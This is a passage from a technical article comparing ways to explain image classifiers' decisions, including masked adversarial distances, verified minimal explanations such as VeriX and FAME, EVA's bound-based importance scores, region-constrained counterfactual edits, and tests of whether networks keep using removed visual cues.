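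### Why not just blank out the pixels?

Replacing pixels takes less compute than attacking them, but the result depends on the replacement. Replacing a black dog's pixels with black leaves the image unchanged, so the dog appears irrelevant however much the classifier relies on it. Hsieh and colleagues prove more generally that a feature already equal to the fill value can't affect an insertion or deletion score.

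The fill colour can change which method scores better. On MNIST, SHAP's deletion score is 66 with a black fill and 648 with a white one, where lower is better, while the Banzhaf search scores 252 and 224. SHAP's own calculation treats black as "missing", which gives it an advantage when the test does the same.

Blanking also produces images unlike those in the training data. If a classifier's confidence falls when a grey square covers a dog's head, the cause could be the square rather than the missing head. A generative model can fill the gap with something more natural, but then the result depends on that model's biases.

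Unlike blanking out part of an image, a masked attack needs no fill value. It also usually stays closer to the original image, although the result may be just as unnatural in other ways. A masked attack searches for the most damaging small change, whereas blanking tests only one replacement.

### Sets that come with a proof

An attack gives only an upper bound on a masked distance, so it can't prove that the outside distance is large. The random ranking in the ImageNet table provides a rough check on the attacks. If only area mattered, as is nearly true for random masks in l2, the inside score should be about 1.9 times the outside score. The measured ratio is 3.1 on ImageNet and 3.0 on MNIST. The attacks may have missed smaller perturbations when they could change only a few features, although pixel limits and curved boundaries could also raise the ratio.

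Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, use a verifier to prove that a set of features guarantees the decision: while these features stay fixed, no perturbation of the others up to a chosen size ε can change it. The masked minimum distance outside the set is therefore greater than ε. They also require the set to be minimal, so that removing any single feature would break the guarantee.

VeriX goes through the features one at a time, allowing each to vary along with those it has already freed. A verifier checks whether any permitted perturbation of these features changes the decision. If the verifier proves that none does, the new feature stays free. If it finds one that does, VeriX adds the feature to the explanation, and the perturbed image is a counterexample that shows which other class the feature helps to rule out.

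A minimal set need not contain the most influential features. In the running example, let ε be 0.6 in l-infinity. Freeing all four features lets the score fall by 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, which is enough to change the decision. If VeriX works from the first feature to the last, it can free the first three, because together they lower the score by at most 4.8, which is too little to change the decision. The explanation is then the fourth feature, which has the smallest weight. In the opposite order, the explanation is the first feature. Fixing any one of the four features is enough to preserve the decision, so each is a valid explanation on its own.

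*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) describes the general relation behind this result. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be changed, within the permitted size, to alter the decision. A set of features that guarantees the decision when fixed must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, or an attacker could alter the decision by changing the features in the one it missed. In the example, altering the decision requires changing all four features, so fixing any one prevents it.

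VeriX makes the choice less arbitrary by ranking pixels by how much altering each one changes the classifier's confidence, then freeing the least influential first. On MNIST, with ε at 5 percent of the pixel range, its explanations contained an average of 181 of the 784 pixels, compared with 294 when it used a random order. Each explanation took about three minutes to compute. The result also depends on ε. For one handwritten 0, no pixel had to stay fixed when ε was 1 percent, so the explanation was empty.

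Freeing many features at once is faster, but two features that are each irrelevant alone can still change the decision together. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this by bounding the combined effect of a whole group, then finishes with VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX. For a convolutional MNIST network, this reduced the average explanation from 160 features with VeriX+ alone to 114, and the time from 57 seconds to 34. For one traffic-sign network, however, the average explanation grew from 313 to 333 features.

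Explanations remain slow to compute for larger networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that standard explanations took over seven hours per image to compute on a CIFAR-10 network with about 230,000 ReLU units. On a network a tenth of that size, they took two and a half hours and contained an average of 461 features. All of these features were included because the verifier ran out of time, not because it found a counterexample, so many of them may be irrelevant.

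De Palma and colleagues propose labelling such features "unknown" and keeping them free. The set of free features then grows until the verifier starts to find perturbations that change the decision. On the smaller network, the new explanations took 19 minutes and contained 462 features on average, of which 210 had a counterexample and 252 were unknown. These explanations are much more informative, though the averages cover only ten images.

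Fel and colleagues use verified bounds to score regions instead of selecting a minimal set. Their method, EVA, computes an upper bound $\overline{A}$ on how far any other class's score can exceed the predicted class's score under the permitted perturbations. The importance of a region $u$ is the drop in this bound when $u$ stays fixed:

$$\mathrm{importance}(u) = \overline{A}(\text{everything may change}) - \overline{A}(\text{everything except } u \text{ may change}).$$

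The difference between two guaranteed bounds is not itself guaranteed. If the true values are 2 and 1, the region's importance should be 1. Loose bounds of 5 and 4.8 would make it 0.2, and another region with tighter bounds could rank above it. Tighter bounds improved EVA's results on MNIST, raising its insertion score from 0.59 to 0.74. The ImageNet version has no such guarantee for its bounds, because it estimates the range of values inside the network from random samples.

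### Repainting a single region

Small perturbations can identify a sensitive region without showing what the classifier responds to there. A counterfactual image makes the change visible, for example by turning a cat into something the classifier calls a tiger. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, point out that ordinary counterfactuals alter too much at once. In one example, an edit that changed the decision from "jay" to "bulbul" altered the bird's head, its feathers, the branch and the copyright caption.

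They therefore restrict the edit to a chosen region. An image generator trained to fill in missing areas repaints that region, while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the target class. In one photograph of a cat, giving tiger colouring to either the paws or the snout was enough to change the decision to "tiger".

Sobieski and colleagues argue that such edits support causal conclusions, since the change of decision must come from the edited region. They are right about the change, but this doesn't show that the original decision relied on the same region. For example, adding stripes to a cat's paws may change the decision to "tiger" even if the plain paws contributed little to the original decision of "cat".

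They compared highly ranked regions with arbitrary ones by trying to change decisions between zebra and sorrel horse, cheetah and cougar, and two breeds of cat. Editing the 20 percent of the image that an attribution method ranked highest changed 97 to 100 percent of decisions, depending on the pair of classes. Editing randomly assigned regions changed 88 to 97 percent of decisions when the regions covered 10 to 20 percent of the image, and 92 to nearly 100 percent when they covered 20 to 30 percent.

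Some of the random regions must have overlapped the animal, and the paired classes are similar. Even so, if editing almost any region can change the decision, success in one region is weak evidence of why the classifier made its original decision. The size of the smallest successful edit could distinguish regions better, but the method doesn't search for it.

### Is sensitivity the same as use?

In a linear classifier, a feature with weight 4 and value 0 contributes nothing to the score, yet changing it is a very effective way to change the decision. The feature's masked distance depends on its weight and the total score, not on its contribution.

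One reply is that "contribution" also depends on a comparison. Saying that the feature contributes nothing assumes that a value of 0 means it is absent. If a value of 1 means it is absent, the same feature contributes −4. This is the fill-value problem again. Masked distances avoid it because they measure the smallest change within the mask that would change the decision. That quantity is well defined, though it isn't always what people want to know.

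Directly measuring a classifier's use of a feature requires a believable version of the image without that feature. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use two sets of composite images whose backgrounds can be swapped without changing the main object, one of which shows birds against land or water. They count a background as a cue only if removing it lowers the predicted class's score by at least a set amount, whether or not the decision changes.

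They then trace the cue's influence through the network. At a chosen layer, they replace the internal values at the cue's location with those from the cue-free image and measure how much of the cue's effect on the score disappears. Suppose the score is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. A replacement that lowers the score to 5.6 removes 80 percent of the effect, while one that lowers it only to 7.7 removes 10 percent.

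In a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, replacement worked in early layers but stopped working in later ones for 86 to 93 percent of the image-cue pairs. It stopped working at a median of 57 to 66 percent of the way through the network, depending on the network and dataset. By then, the cue's influence had spread to other locations.

In the paper's title, "keep using visual cues after they are removed" refers to removal inside the network. Wang and Lu selected cues whose removal from the input image changes the score, so their result is no objection to masking input pixels. It is a reason for caution about maps that use deep layers to locate evidence, since information about the water may by then be present at the bird's location. It also means that an attack on background pixels can work by changing what the network computes for the object.

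Images like these would allow a direct test of masked attacks. If networks that rely heavily on the background needed background perturbations as large as those other networks need, masked distance would be a poor guide to how much a network uses the background. Neither Hsieh and colleagues nor Wang and Lu made this comparison.

### Empty areas, invisible patterns and redundant evidence

Masked distances often mark empty parts of an image as important. Black pixels around a handwritten digit, for example, can matter because a stroke there would produce another digit. Wu and colleagues found the same in a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. Explanations of its estimates included bare ground where the centre line could have been.

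The absence of a stroke is evidence, so this result is not an error. A 7 differs from a 9 partly because nothing closes the loop at the upper left. When Hsieh and colleagues used targeted attacks to ask why a 7 was not a 9, their method highlighted the upper left. When they asked why it was not a 2, the method highlighted the lower right. Fel and colleagues allow only increases or only decreases in pixel values, which separates places where a stroke is missing from places where one is present.

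Patterns that people can't see are a harder problem. Hsieh and colleagues reply that the regions their method selects often look meaningful, such as a dog's face. But an attack can exploit an invisible pattern there as well as anywhere else, so a sensible location doesn't prove that the classifier uses the face's visible features. One could fairly answer that an explanation should describe the classifier, including its sensitivity to such patterns, but then the highlighted face shouldn't be read as evidence that the classifier recognises faces.

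The selected pixels are also unstable. On MNIST, Hsieh and colleagues found that changing an image by at most 0.1 could replace 61 percent of the pixels their method selected, compared with 20 percent for expected gradients. They suggest this reflects the network's own sensitivity.

Redundant evidence affects the two distances differently. In the earlier example where the score depended on the larger of two features, the inside distance for either feature is infinite, so both look unimportant. The outside distance correctly shows that each matters, because fixing either feature is enough to preserve the decision. A study of one region would detect this redundancy only if it also attacked the rest of the input. However, a minimal explanation would list only one of the two features, without indicating that the other could replace it.

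### Do robust networks give clearer regions?

Adversarial training might make explanations easier to read by reducing a network's sensitivity to invisible patterns. In 2019, Etmann and colleagues studied the observation that robust networks have gradients that look more like the input image. They measured this alignment as

$$\frac{|x \cdot g|}{\|g\|},$$

where $x$ is the image and $g$ is the gradient of the score. For a linear classifier with no constant term, $g$ is the weight vector, so the alignment is exactly the minimum l2 distance. In deep networks, they found a weaker relation. Alignment also says nothing about which region a network depends on, because a bright background can contribute to it as much as an object can.

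The window tests in Luo's *ExploreADV* give a rough indication of how concentrated a network's sensitivity is. On CIFAR-10, attacking the most vulnerable 10 by 10 window of an ordinary convolutional network took a perturbation 5.1 times as large as attacking the whole image did. The ratio was 3.8 for a defended convolutional network and 3.1 for a defended residual one. It would be about 10 if sensitivity were equal everywhere, so the lower ratios suggest that sensitivity is more concentrated in the defended networks. The evidence is weak because it comes from only three networks and an attack that may overestimate the perturbation needed in small windows.

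Verified explanations don't yet settle the question. The two large networks that De Palma and colleagues tested had both been robustly trained. For one handwritten digit, the pixels with counterexamples covered a small part of the image and suggested a recognisable change to the digit. But on CIFAR-10, explanations for the smaller network still contained more than 450 features. They did not test the same architectures with ordinary training, so their results can't show whether robust training made the explanations clearer.
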